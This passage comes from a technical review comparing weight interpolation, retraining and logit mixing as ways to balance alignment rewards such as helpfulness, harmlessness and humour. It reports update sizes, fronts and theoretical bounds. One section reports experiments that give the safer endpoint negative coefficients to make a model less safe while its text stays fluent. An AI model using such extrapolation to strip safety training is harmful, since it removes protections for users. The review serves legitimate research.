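Rounding can also affect the interpolation. If two endpoints differ by a single BF16 step on some weight, no BF16 value lies between them, so a blend in BF16 takes the first endpoint's value when λ is below 0.5 and the second's when λ is above 0.5. These weights would all switch at the same λ instead of changing gradually. Running the blend in 32-bit precision avoids the problem. This rounding could matter for very small updates, but none of these studies tested it.

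### How large the updates are

The size of the whole update matters more for interpolation than the number of unchanged weights. In the full fine-tune in *What Broke & Why*, the relative change was about 0.11 percent in both the attention and the feed-forward weights. No single weight moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar change, 0.14 percent, for both Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' image classifiers, whose scores closely followed a quadratic along the merging path, had moved by 1 to 2 percent. Papers may compute these ratios differently, but the reinforcement learning updates seem to be about ten times smaller than the classifiers' updates.

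Supervised updates are usually larger than those from reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that they were 10 to 100 times longer, and *Decouple before Integration* (2026) found a ratio of about 30. If the curvature were the same, an update 30 times as long would have a second-order error 900 times as large.

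Such a ratio also causes problems when blending a supervised endpoint with a reinforcement learning one. At λ = 0.5, the supervised part of the combined update is still 30 times as long as the reinforcement learning part. *Decouple before Integration* attributes the poor results of standard merging methods on such pairs to this imbalance.

### Small updates can be concentrated

An average change of 0.1 percent is a poor guide to how strongly a model's behaviour depends on it. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose weights have a typical size of 0.02, a random 0.1 percent change spread evenly moves each weight by about 0.00002 and can alter the layer's output by at most about 0.0026 for an input of length 1. A change of the same total size concentrated in a single direction can alter the output by up to 0.082, about 32 times as much.

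Reinforcement learning updates may be closer to the second case. Cai and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by strength, to the update to each weight matrix. They kept only the strongest component, rescaled it to the length of the full update, and added it to the starting checkpoint. Across their models, this recovered an average of 99 percent of the reasoning performance. The procedure did not work for supervised fine-tuning, which needed many more components.

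Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates with over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, which seems to show the opposite. But rank counts every nonzero component, however weak, so a matrix can have full rank even if one component produces nearly all of the useful effect.

Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of their single component, which amounts to interpolating between the starting checkpoint and a simplified endpoint. Performance rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 70 percent of full strength, so most of the change in behaviour came well before the endpoint. Assuming that improvement is proportional to strength would therefore have led to the wrong coefficient, even with an update this small.

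### Interpolating back to the starting checkpoint

The simplest use of interpolation involves only one trained endpoint. It adds a fraction η of the update τ to the starting checkpoint:

θ(η) = θ0 + ητ

The interpolated model is the original model at η = 0 and the aligned model at η = 1. The trade-off is between the reward and whatever alignment training damaged.

We can expect a good trade-off near the start because the reward grows in proportion to η, while KL grows with η². Halving a small update therefore halves the reward gain but quarters the KL. For larger changes the advantage is smaller but can still be substantial. In the earlier example with three possible answers, mixing the helpful endpoint's logits evenly with the reference's keeps 69 percent of the reward gain and 42 percent of the KL. Averaging the weights approximates this mixture when the update is small enough.

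*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of interpolation on Gemma 7B. The method first trains several policies on the same reward, each with a KL penalty measured against a running average of its own weights instead of the fixed starting checkpoint. It then merges the policies and interpolates between the merged model and the starting checkpoint. Lowering the interpolation coefficient η from 1 (the merged model) to 0 (the starting checkpoint) traces a curve from high reward and high KL to low reward and low KL. At the same KL, models on this curve had higher reward than checkpoints from ordinary training runs. WARP then repeats the process from a model partway along the curve, and the next curve is better again.

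The comparison does not isolate the benefit of interpolation, because the improved curve also depends on the moving penalty and on merging several policies. WARP also uses more compute than the single runs in the comparison, because it needs several training runs per round.

WARP merges its policies along an arc instead of a straight line to preserve the length of the update, which is the change in weights from the starting checkpoint. If two updates are equally long and at right angles, their plain average is only 71 percent as long as either. Blending a helpful and a harmless endpoint along a straight line therefore also moves the weights partway back to the starting checkpoint, which may lose some of both rewards.

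*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured retained abilities instead of KL. RLHF can cause a model to lose skills from pretraining, which is called the "alignment tax". This loss was pronounced on standard language tasks in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model from 2023. Of the many methods compared for reducing it, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and retained abilities. Later work by Shenfeld and colleagues links KL to forgetting, which suggests that moving partway back to the pre-RLHF weights helps because it lowers KL quickly. However, they tested trained models, not blends.

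The 2023 paper also found that averaging different layers gave very different trade-offs, and that averaging the lower layers was particularly beneficial. Its improved method sets a separate coefficient for each group of layers. The quadratic theory predicts that separate coefficients help whenever the best coefficient differs between parameters.

### Why this case is easier than blending two endpoints

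Interpolating a model with its own starting checkpoint involves only one update, so each weight keeps part of its change or loses it, with no conflict from a second update. The distance between the endpoints is also shorter than when blending two equally long updates that are at right angles or opposite. Compared with interpolating back to the starting checkpoint, the second-order error at the midpoint is twice as large for updates at right angles and four times as large for opposite updates.

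An aligned model's starting checkpoint is usually also its reference policy, so in theory the ideal models between the two are those trained with a stronger KL penalty. Between two aligned models, the ideal models depend on two rewards and may include behaviour that neither endpoint shows often. Success in the first, easier case is good evidence that a single alignment update can be scaled down smoothly, but it doesn't establish that two such updates can be combined well.

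Results conflict on whether small updates make models trained with reinforcement learning easier to merge. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models trained on different tasks using TIES, a method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest. Across several starting models, merging lowered supervised models' instruction-following scores by 18 to 36 percent. For models trained with GRPO, the effect ranged from a 4.6 percent loss to a 0.4 percent gain.

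*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found the reverse with one pair of each kind. Every merging method it tried made the reinforcement learning pair worse and the supervised pair better. The supervised models had more room to improve because they started with low accuracy, but that does not explain why the reinforcement learning pair got worse. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) also argues, based on results from agents trained for coding, tool use and long-context memory, that existing merging methods suit reinforcement learning updates poorly.

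None of these studies both measured the size of two alignment updates and compared blends of the resulting models, across a range of coefficients, with retrained models. They therefore don't show how small an update must be for its blends to match retraining, or whether update size predicts the match at all.

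## Experiments that compare interpolation with retraining

To find out whether a blend is a good compromise, researchers have to compare it with models trained on a mix of the rewards, even though interpolation is meant to make that training unnecessary. They first train one model per reward from a shared checkpoint, then blend the models' weights at several values of λ and evaluate the results, which takes no further training. Next, they train new models from the same checkpoint on (1−µ)R1 + µR2 for several values of µ, with the same data, algorithm and settings. Plotting every model with one reward on each axis gives one curve for the blends and another for the retrained models.

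Rame and colleagues summarize each curve by its hypervolume, which they define as the area over the curve, up to an optimal point with a high score on both rewards. A lower value is therefore better. Other papers often measure the area under the curve, in which case a higher value is better. For example, if hypothetical model A scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, model B scores 3 and 9, and the optimal point is 9 on both, the area above the straight line from A to B is 18. If the curve instead runs straight from A to a model C, which scores 7 on both, and then straight to B, the area falls to 12.

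Hypervolume depends on the units of the rewards, so its values aren't comparable across tasks. It also doesn't take λ into account, so the late path described earlier would not score lower for reaching its best compromise at λ = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### The rewarded soups fronts

In 2023, Rame and colleagues made this comparison with Meta's LLaMA-7B, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They trained LoRA adapters with PPO to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts. One reward model scored the summaries for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the source. They also compared full fronts for an image-captioning model, using BLEU1 and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with human captions.

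| Task | Hypervolume of blends | Hypervolume of retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The blends' area is 8 percent larger than the retrained models' on Reuters and less than 1 percent smaller on Reddit. These figures have no error bars, so the Reuters difference may not be real. For captions, the researchers trained each endpoint a second time with a different random seed. The fronts varied somewhat but always stayed above the straight line between the endpoints.

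The text does not give the number of retrained models used for each of these fronts. For some other tasks, Rame and colleagues trained only one comparison model, at µ = 0.5, to save computation. The LLaMA tasks among these were answering technical questions, writing movie reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. The curve for the interpolated models passed through the retrained model's point, but this comparison covers only the middle of the front.

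The rewards in those three tasks were also unlikely to conflict, because all the reward models assessed whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training procedure. The assistant task took its prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but it also used these general reward models instead of scoring each quality separately. The study therefore provides little evidence about trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness.

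Its outputs were also very short, with lengths drawn at random between 16 and 32 tokens, so differences between the endpoints had little room to build up. In one published example, the models summarize a story about mobs in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness endpoint's summary covers the killings and the United Nations' reaction, and runs out of tokens mid-sentence. The faithfulness endpoint's summary is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The summaries in between generally get shorter as λ rises, but not every detail fades gradually. The death toll of nine appears only at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and in neither endpoint's summary.

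Rame and colleagues checked the fluency of the news summaries by measuring their perplexity under two other language models. As λ changed, the perplexity moved between the endpoints' values, with no sign of broken text. They also doubled the length of training for news summaries and captions to test whether this would push the endpoints too far apart, and the blends still did well. They conclude that a shared starting checkpoint is the only condition for connectivity. That conclusion is too strong, because Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from one checkpoint and found that they formed disconnected groups.

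### Rewards plotted against λ

Even when two fronts match, a user still needs a way to choose λ. Rame and colleagues studied this choice for captions but not for LLaMA. Both rewards changed monotonically with λ. Setting λ = µ came close to optimal, and choosing λ on separate validation data also worked well.

They then plotted the rewards of retrained models against µ and got curves similar to those of the blends against λ. This is stronger evidence for λ = µ than the combined reward alone, which is flat near its peak and so may drop only slightly when λ is badly chosen. Similar curves mean that a blend at λ = 0.3 balances the two metrics in roughly the same way as a model retrained at µ = 0.3.

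Captioning is a favourable case, though. BLEU1 and ROUGE both measure overlap with the same human captions, and the starting checkpoint had already been trained with reinforcement learning on a third overlap metric, CIDEr. The quadratic theory predicts λ = µ when the endpoints have equal gaps on the two rewards, and equal gaps are more likely for such similar metrics than for unrelated reward models.

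The same paper estimates how many retrained models it takes to serve a population of users as well as blends of two endpoints do. It assumes that users' preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gives each user the best of 11 blends or the best of M retrained models. Retraining matched the blends only when M was much larger than 2. But the calculation averages over every possible choice of M values from a grid of 11, including poor ones such as 0.4 and 0.5 together. A developer who could train only a few models would space the values out and need fewer models than the calculation suggests. Picking the best of 11 noisy scores also favours the blends slightly whenever M is smaller than 11.

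### From lenient to strict tests of code

More recently, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models on competition programming problems, where a program must give the right answers within time and memory limits. Because small test inputs cannot expose a slow, brute-force program, they built a series of increasingly strict rewards by including tests with longer inputs. A program earned the reward if it passed every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ, for k from 2 to 6, or, in the strictest version, every test.

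They trained a separate model for each of these six settings, always starting from the same supervised checkpoint. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they repeated the series for plain reasoning, for reasoning with a Python tool and for an agent with a terminal. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for plain reasoning. They then evaluated all models on the full set of tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. They ran each program's tests in order of size and classified the program by its first failure.

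On hard problems, models trained with stricter tests exceeded the time or memory limit less often but gave wrong answers or crashed more often. The share of problems they solved hardly changed. The smaller model showed the same pattern on medium problems, which suggests that the trade-off appears wherever problems are near the limit of a model's ability.

A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, so some of these failures could be in the wrong category. Zheng and colleagues reran the programs with 100 times the time limit, and 16 to 40 percent passed every test. For programs that were still too slow, they used a language model as a judge and checked disagreements by hand. They moved 5 to 32 percent of the original time and memory failures into the correctness category, and the trade-off remained.

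They then interpolated between a model trained with lenient tests and one trained with strict tests. As the coefficient rose, correctness failures smoothly replaced time and memory failures, while the solve rate stayed nearly flat. In their plots, the interpolated models follow the same frontier as the separately trained models, so two training runs were enough to reproduce a frontier that had otherwise required training the whole series.

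Some of this agreement follows from sorting every program into one of four categories: correct, over the limits, wrong or unreadable. If 40 percent of programs are correct and almost none are unreadable, the over-limit and wrong programs must add up to about 60 percent. Every model with that solve rate therefore lies on the same straight line, however it was made. Blending moved a model along this line without lowering its solve rate, which the categories alone do not guarantee.

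The rewards also conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness might. A fast, correct program earns the reward in all six settings, so the choice is mostly between two ways of failing. The solve rate is the strictest reward measured on new problems, so the leniently trained models did almost as well on that reward as the models trained for it. The experiment cannot test λ = µ either, because the six settings are thresholds rather than preference weights.

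Although the solve rate is flat, many individual problems are solved at some coefficients and not at others. Across all the coefficients that Zheng and colleagues tried, including some outside the range from 0 to 1, models solved 24.4 percent of the hard problems at every coefficient, 28.5 percent at none, and the other 47.2 percent at only some. Models with neighbouring coefficients shared more than 80 percent of their solved problems, but the overlap fell steadily with distance, to about 55 percent between the furthest apart. With ten attempts per problem, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but chance alone would not produce the steady fall.

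Coefficients below 0 or above 1 extrapolate beyond an endpoint. From −0.5 to 1.5, the solve rate stayed nearly flat and the failures kept shifting in the same direction, even past the strict endpoint. At more extreme values, models ran out of tokens more and more often without producing a readable answer, and the solve rate dropped. The smaller model had a narrower safe range, and unreadable answers dominated below −1.

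At a coefficient of 2, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict endpoint's (95 percent confidence interval, 1.04 to 1.27) on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved. On problems where the strict endpoint's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast.

Tsoi and Dönmez's comparison from the same year gives more direct evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. Its results were mixed and less favourable to interpolation.

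### A bound tested on driving scenarios

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* gives a theoretical bound on the reward that interpolation can lose. Its method, SAGE, generates dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving software. The training reward for one endpoint model weighted causing collisions or near misses at 0.9 and realistic driving at 0.1. The other endpoint was trained with these reward weights reversed.

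The bound does not require quadratic rewards, but it does require each endpoint to be at the peak of its own training reward. It also assumes that the slope of endpoint i's reward changes by at most Li per unit of distance, and that the user's reward curves downwards by at least m in every direction. The user's reward can always be written as c1 times the first endpoint's reward plus c2 times the second's. If d is the distance between the endpoints, the best blend falls short of the best possible model by at most

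max(|c1|L1, |c2|L2)² · d² / (2m)

The proof limits the slope of the user's reward at a blend. If that slope has size g, the reward's curvature means its peak is at most g²/(2m) higher. Each endpoint's reward has zero slope at its own endpoint, so its slope at the blend is at most Li times the distance between the blend and that endpoint. The slope of the user's reward is then at most the sum of these two limits, weighted by the sizes of c1 and c2.

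This addition ignores the main advantage of blending, which is that the two slopes point in opposite directions and can cancel. If two rewards have the same curvature m in every direction and a user weights them equally, the midpoint is optimal. Yet the bound allows a loss of md²/8 there, which is exactly what the user would lose by choosing an endpoint. The argument applies to every model on the line, including both endpoints, so we cannot use it to show that blending helps.

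The curvature assumption is also doubtful for a whole network. Symmetries leave some directions flat, which makes m zero and the bound infinite. The paper argues that the assumption is reasonable close to a good solution and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, adds curvature. But weight decay changes the training objective, not the reward the user cares about.

When the rewards are quadratic with equal curvature in every direction, the paper calculates the loss from interpolation exactly. With endpoints trained at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is zero for any preference between 0.1 and 0.9, and outside that range it grows with the square of the distance from the range. More specialized endpoints therefore cover a wider range of preferences, although the paper's commentary states the opposite.

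The experiments tested generated scenarios against four kinds of driver. The table gives results for a driver that replayed a recorded trajectory and a reinforcement learning agent that could react.

| Weight on causing collisions | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the replayed driver | 16.3% | 50.4% | 76.2% |
| Penalty for unrealistic behaviour | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.43 |
| Collisions with the reacting driver | 11.2% | 13.7% | 28.4% |
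| Penalty for unrealistic behaviour | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

Every row changes monotonically, but how good the compromise is depends on the driver. Against the replayed driver, the middle setting produces 57 percent of the possible increase in collisions with 14 percent of the increase in the penalty. Against the reacting driver, it produces only 14 percent of the possible increase in collisions with the same 14 percent of the increase in the penalty. Its collision rate there is also well below the straight-line value of 19.8 percent, so the path fails the no-dip test.

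These figures may not reflect interpolation alone. SAGE's text presents the three settings as steps along the interpolation path, but the table's caption describes training with separate weights. SAGE also generates several candidate trajectories and picks the one that scores best under the user's weighting, which could produce a smooth trade-off even if the model's weights never changed. Its front plot compares weight interpolation only with other ways of combining the two endpoints, so it can't show how close any of them came to retraining.

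### How good a yardstick is retraining?

A blend that matches a retrained model may still perform poorly, because the retraining itself may have worked badly. Rame and colleagues trained models to locate objects in images, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. A model retrained on all three rewards and an equal average of three specialists, each trained on one reward, both performed only about as well as the starting checkpoint.

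In their image-generation experiment with two aesthetic rewards, the blends did better than the retrained models, so retraining had clearly missed better trade-offs. They suggest that averaging also reduces the random variation between training runs, as it does when all the models share one objective. But in a simulated walking task, a model retrained at µ = 0.5 did slightly better than the blends.

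Retraining can fall short even when it uses the reward weights the user wants. The rewards' gradients may conflict, or one reward may vary much more than another and dominate the updates. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, add that easier objectives soon stop improving but keep their full share of the training signal.

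They tried to correct this by changing the rewards during training. Their simpler method checks at each step whether the latest model extends the front found so far. It multiplies the rewards by 0.5 if the model doesn't extend the front and by up to 2 if it extends it a lot. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and compared the method with three fixed weightings under three reinforcement learning algorithms. The method had better average scores on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons and mixed results in the other five.

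Lu and colleagues report that a second method, which reallocates weight among the objectives using their gradients, produced better fronts than all three fixed weightings on every objective. If that holds more widely, blends that only match fixed-weight retraining still fall short of the best attainable trade-offs.

As model E illustrated earlier, no weighted sum selects a model where the front bends inwards, and better optimization cannot change this either. Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards higher rewards until it touches the front for the last time, which never happens on an inward bend. Suppose the only attainable compromise between models A and B is a model F that scores 5.5 on both rewards. F is on the Pareto front because neither A nor B beats it on both. Yet for every µ, F's combined reward is 5.5 and either A or B has at least 6, so even perfect retraining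 would never produce F.

A blend could land on F because interpolation does not maximize a weighted sum. Lu and colleagues treat merging with fixed weights as subject to the same limit, but their geometric argument covers only methods that maximize such a sum. If the retrained front is drawn as a straight line from A to B, as is usual, interpolation would appear to fall short of retraining at F, because the line passes through 6 on both rewards even though no retrained model achieved that compromise.

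A front of retrained models can also look too low simply because it comes from too few runs. Rame and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work that small changes in preference can cause large changes in the retrained model. On a nearly straight front, most values of µ lead to a model near one end or the other. A handful of runs may then leave the middle almost empty, with few retrained models to compare with the interpolated ones there.

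It is unclear how often inward bends occur with language models. Lu and colleagues argue that they are likely because rewards depend on the weights in a highly nonlinear way. But answering each prompt with either model A or model B, chosen at random, gives an average of 6 on both rewards, which beats F. The same method works for any two models, so a network flexible enough to reproduce such random choices has no inward bends in its front. Any inward bends must therefore come from limits in the network or its training.

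But few users would want that kind of compromise, because half of the answers would come from a model with a harmlessness of 3. Its average rewards would be the same as those of a model that scores 6 on both qualities every time, and so would a hypervolume calculated from them.

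## Experiments that compare weight interpolation with mixing outputs

Weight interpolation can be compared with retraining, but retraining takes a lot of compute and can go wrong. Logit mixing is an easier baseline because it uses the same two endpoints as weight interpolation and needs no further training. In theory, logit mixing gives the best policy for every preference, apart from errors caused by mixing token by token, and weight interpolation approximates it only when the endpoints are close. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of what a user loses by blending weights instead of outputs.

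### One token from two models

To write a response by logit mixing, a program repeats four steps for every token:

1. Both endpoints read the prompt and the response so far.
2. Each endpoint computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The program averages the two lists of logits, with a share of 1−λ for the first endpoint and λ for the second.
4. It converts the averages to probabilities with softmax, picks a token, and adds it to the response that both endpoints will read next.

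Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe, and the answer has only three possible first words. The logits below are invented.

| First word | Helpful endpoint | Harmless endpoint | Average at λ = 0.5 | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Adults | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 51% |
| Sorry | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 24% |

The most likely first word is "Adults", which is the second most likely under each endpoint. Both endpoints then continue a sentence that neither would probably have started.

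In the last step, Liu and colleagues sample a token according to the probabilities, while Shi and colleagues' method, MOD, takes the most probable one. Weight interpolation averages the weights once, before generation, and then runs a single ordinary model.

### Costs and requirements

The table compares the two methods for a pair of fully fine-tuned models with seven billion weights each, stored at 16 bits per weight.

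| | Weight interpolation | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints must share | Architecture and starting checkpoint | Tokenizer |
| Memory for weights | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| Model runs per token | 1 | 2 |
| Memory to serve ten different preferences at once | 140 GB | 28 GB |

Logit mixing does better in the last row because it can use the same two endpoint models for any number of preferences, while weight interpolation needs a separate set of averaged weights for each value of λ. Logit mixing still takes twice as much computation per token.

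Shi and colleagues reduce the memory requirement either by using low-rank adapters, so that the endpoints share one frozen base model, or by spreading the endpoints across machines. Adapters don't reduce the computation, because the base model must still run once with each adapter. Each endpoint also needs its own cache of earlier tokens, which for Llama-2-7B takes about half a megabyte per token.

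Logit mixing requires models to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because averaging two logits only makes sense if they refer to the same token. Chan and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting every model's predictions from tokens to bytes.

Shi and colleagues mixed the logits of a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which weight interpolation cannot combine because their architectures differ. With 75 percent of the mixing weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. It scored 44 on maths problems, compared with 33 for the coding model, but the larger models scored 45.5 and 49.5 alone. With roughly equal mixing weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, below all three models. Logit mixing can therefore also fail the no-dip test, at least when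 the models were not trained from the same reference policy, which the theory requires.

### Captions and a chat model

In an early comparison, Rame and colleagues took two captioning models, one trained on BLEU1 and the other on ROUGE, and averaged their predictions instead of their weights. Averaging the predictions scored higher. They considered the comparison unfair because averaging predictions doubles the compute needed for inference, and they used it mainly to argue that weight interpolation works by approximating an average of predictions.

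Whether the comparison is unfair depends on what the user would do with the extra computation that mixing requires. A user with a reward model could have the averaged model write two captions and keep the better one, which takes about as much computation as mixing. The original comparison shows that averaging the weights loses something, but comparing mixing with this two-caption method would show whether mixing is worth the extra computation.

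Liu and colleagues found that blending weights scored worse than blending logits, even in the easier case of blending a model with its own starting checkpoint. They blended the public supervised and preference-trained checkpoints of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, using each method at 11 values of λ from 0 to 2. They then used GPT-4 to score the answers to the 160 questions in MT-Bench.

They also suggest using logit mixing to find a good setting and then retraining once at that setting, which avoids having to run two models indefinitely. On MT-Bench, logit mixing scored close to its peak at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to doubling the KL penalty. They retrained Zephyr with the doubled penalty, and it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. The retrained model was better at maths, which alignment training tends to damage, and had a higher average on a leaderboard of general benchmarks. One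 extra training run replaced a search over many penalties, and the retrained model takes no more compute to run than the original.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour

In 2024, Shi and colleagues made the more relevant comparison for trade-offs between rewards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, then used PPO to train separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For each pair of rewards, they compared logit mixing, weight interpolation and retraining by scoring responses to 2,000 prompts.

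Logit mixing had a clearly better front than weight interpolation for all three pairs, but it did worse than retraining for harmlessness and humour. In a similar experiment on Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, its front was generally above those of weight interpolation and retraining.

They also blended all three endpoints. In the headline result, with the three rewards weighted equally, logit mixing achieved a combined reward of 0.44, which is 12.8 percent higher than the 0.39 from weight interpolation. That percentage depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the models' order unchanged but reduce the improvement to 3.6 percent.

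The table gives the combined reward at all ten mixed settings. The last column is calculated from the scores Shi and colleagues report for the three endpoints.

| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Logit mixing | Weight interpolation | Best single endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
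| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

Logit mixing beats weight interpolation at seven of the ten settings and loses to it at three, but a single unblended endpoint beats both at all ten. A user who weights the three rewards equally would do best with the humour endpoint. Compared with that endpoint, the equal logit mixture scores 0.26 higher in helpfulness and 0.05 higher in harmlessness, but 0.97 lower in humour.

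This doesn't contradict the theory, because logit mixing is optimal for the reward minus the KL penalty, and the table leaves out the penalty. A mixture of three endpoints that differ from the reference policy in different directions may stay much closer to it than any of them does. Shi and colleagues could not check this directly, because MOD always picks the most probable token and so doesn't define a distribution whose KL they could measure. But a user who cares only about the weighted sum of these rewards has no reason to blend these models.

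The three settings at which weight interpolation wins all have a large weight on helpfulness. At every setting in the table, in fact, the weight-averaged model is more helpful than the logit mixture and does worse on both of the other rewards. It behaves as if the user had asked for more helpfulness. For example, these two blends have different coefficients but very similar rewards:

| Blend | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
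|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Logit mixing at equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Part of the gap in the three-reward comparison arises because the same coefficients produce different trade-offs in the two methods, not because averaging weights gives worse compromises. A user could close that part of the gap by choosing different coefficients for the averaged weights. This difference in coefficients can't explain the results for pairs of rewards, because a front includes every point on the path, regardless of which λ produced it.

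Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, compared the two methods again in a similar setup, with the same base model, dataset and reward models. Their target was the square of a weighted average of the rewards' square roots, rather than a weighted sum. This target favours balanced rewards. With equal weights, rewards of 1 and 1 give 1, while rewards of 2 and 0 give only 0.5. They measured how far each model's rewards were from reaching a set level of this target. Logit mixing came closer in seven of ten cases and weight interpolation in three.

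The choice of coefficients often mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Xiong and Singh's own method also mixes logits, but it repeatedly measures the rewards and adjusts the coefficients to favour whichever reward is too low. The table shows the distance from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness, where lower is better.

| Weights on harmlessness, helpfulness | Weight interpolation | Logit mixing | Logit mixing with adjusted coefficients |
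|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.229 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.666 | 0.079 | 0.051 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.800 | 0.067 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.153 | 1.137 | 0.184 |

For harmlessness and humour, adjusting the coefficients helped much less at three of the five settings and made the result very slightly worse at one of them. Xiong and Singh did not adjust the coefficients for weight interpolation, so the experiment cannot show whether weight interpolation would then have done as well as mixing outputs.

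### Other penalties

Shi and colleagues also tested endpoints trained with penalties other than the usual KL. They trained each pair of endpoints from Alpaca-7B with a variant of DPO, one on comparisons that favoured better answers and the other on comparisons that favoured safer ones. They did this for four penalties: KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and α-divergences with α at 0.3 and 0.5. Logit mixing generally had a better Pareto front than weight interpolation. For KL, the only penalty for which they had a retraining method, retraining did slightly better than logit mixing. These scores come from only 200 prompts.

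The right way to mix outputs depends on the penalty. For an α-divergence, MOD replaces the geometric mean of the endpoints' probabilities with another kind of average, which is lower when the endpoints disagree. If one endpoint gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, an even geometric mean is 0.30 and the average for α = 0.5 is about 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the plain average.

Averages that favor outputs likely under every distribution being combined also seem to work better for ordinary language models. In 2026, Chan and colleagues combined models and prompts on several text-generation tasks and found that geometric mixtures and similar averages consistently outperformed averaging the probabilities, but they did not test averaged weights.

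### Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1

The two methods differ most when one coefficient is negative. Shi and colleagues combined an endpoint for better answers with an endpoint for safer answers. They gave the safer endpoint a coefficient of −1, −2, −3 or −4, which is meant to make the model less safe, and raised the other coefficient to keep the sum at 1. With logit mixing, the harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.3 for the unmixed endpoint to −14.9 at a coefficient of −4, and the text remained fluent. With weight averaging, the model no longer produced meaningful responses at −2 and below, and in one example it repeated a single word.

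This difference is expected from the second-order theory, in which the error from averaging weights instead of logits is roughly proportional to λ(1−λ). The size of this factor is 0.25 at the midpoint, 2 at λ = −1, 6 at λ = −2 and 20 at λ = −4. The error at λ = −4 is therefore about 80 times as large as at the midpoint, if the approximation still applies that far out. Logit mixing avoids this error because it doesn't change the weights. A collapse this far outside the endpoints doesn't imply a problem between them. Zheng and colleagues' coding models, for instance, tolerated coefficients from −0.5 to 1.5.

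Logit mixing has limits too, because extrapolation magnifies any errors in the endpoints. At λ = 10, the mixed logits are ten times the aligned model's logits minus nine times the reference model's. If training left one of the aligned model's logits 0.2 too high, the mixed logit is 2 too high, which multiplies that token's probability relative to the other tokens by about seven.

Liu and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding claims, then mixed it with its reference model at values of λ up to 10. At very low λ, the model invented arguments. At λ = 2, it rewrote the given arguments correctly. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

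The summarization experiment by Liu and colleagues gave a less clear answer about where the breakdown starts. The mixtures had matched retrained models even at high λ, but they also measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the summary that people preferred, out of two written in advance. On this measure, the mixtures were close to the retrained models at small λ and moved away from them as λ increased.

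### Using the gap to test for nonlinearity

Averaging weights is the same as mixing logits if the logits are linear in the weights, so any difference between the two methods beyond sampling noise indicates that the logits change nonlinearly along the interpolation path. Anyone with two compatible endpoint models can run this test without retraining.

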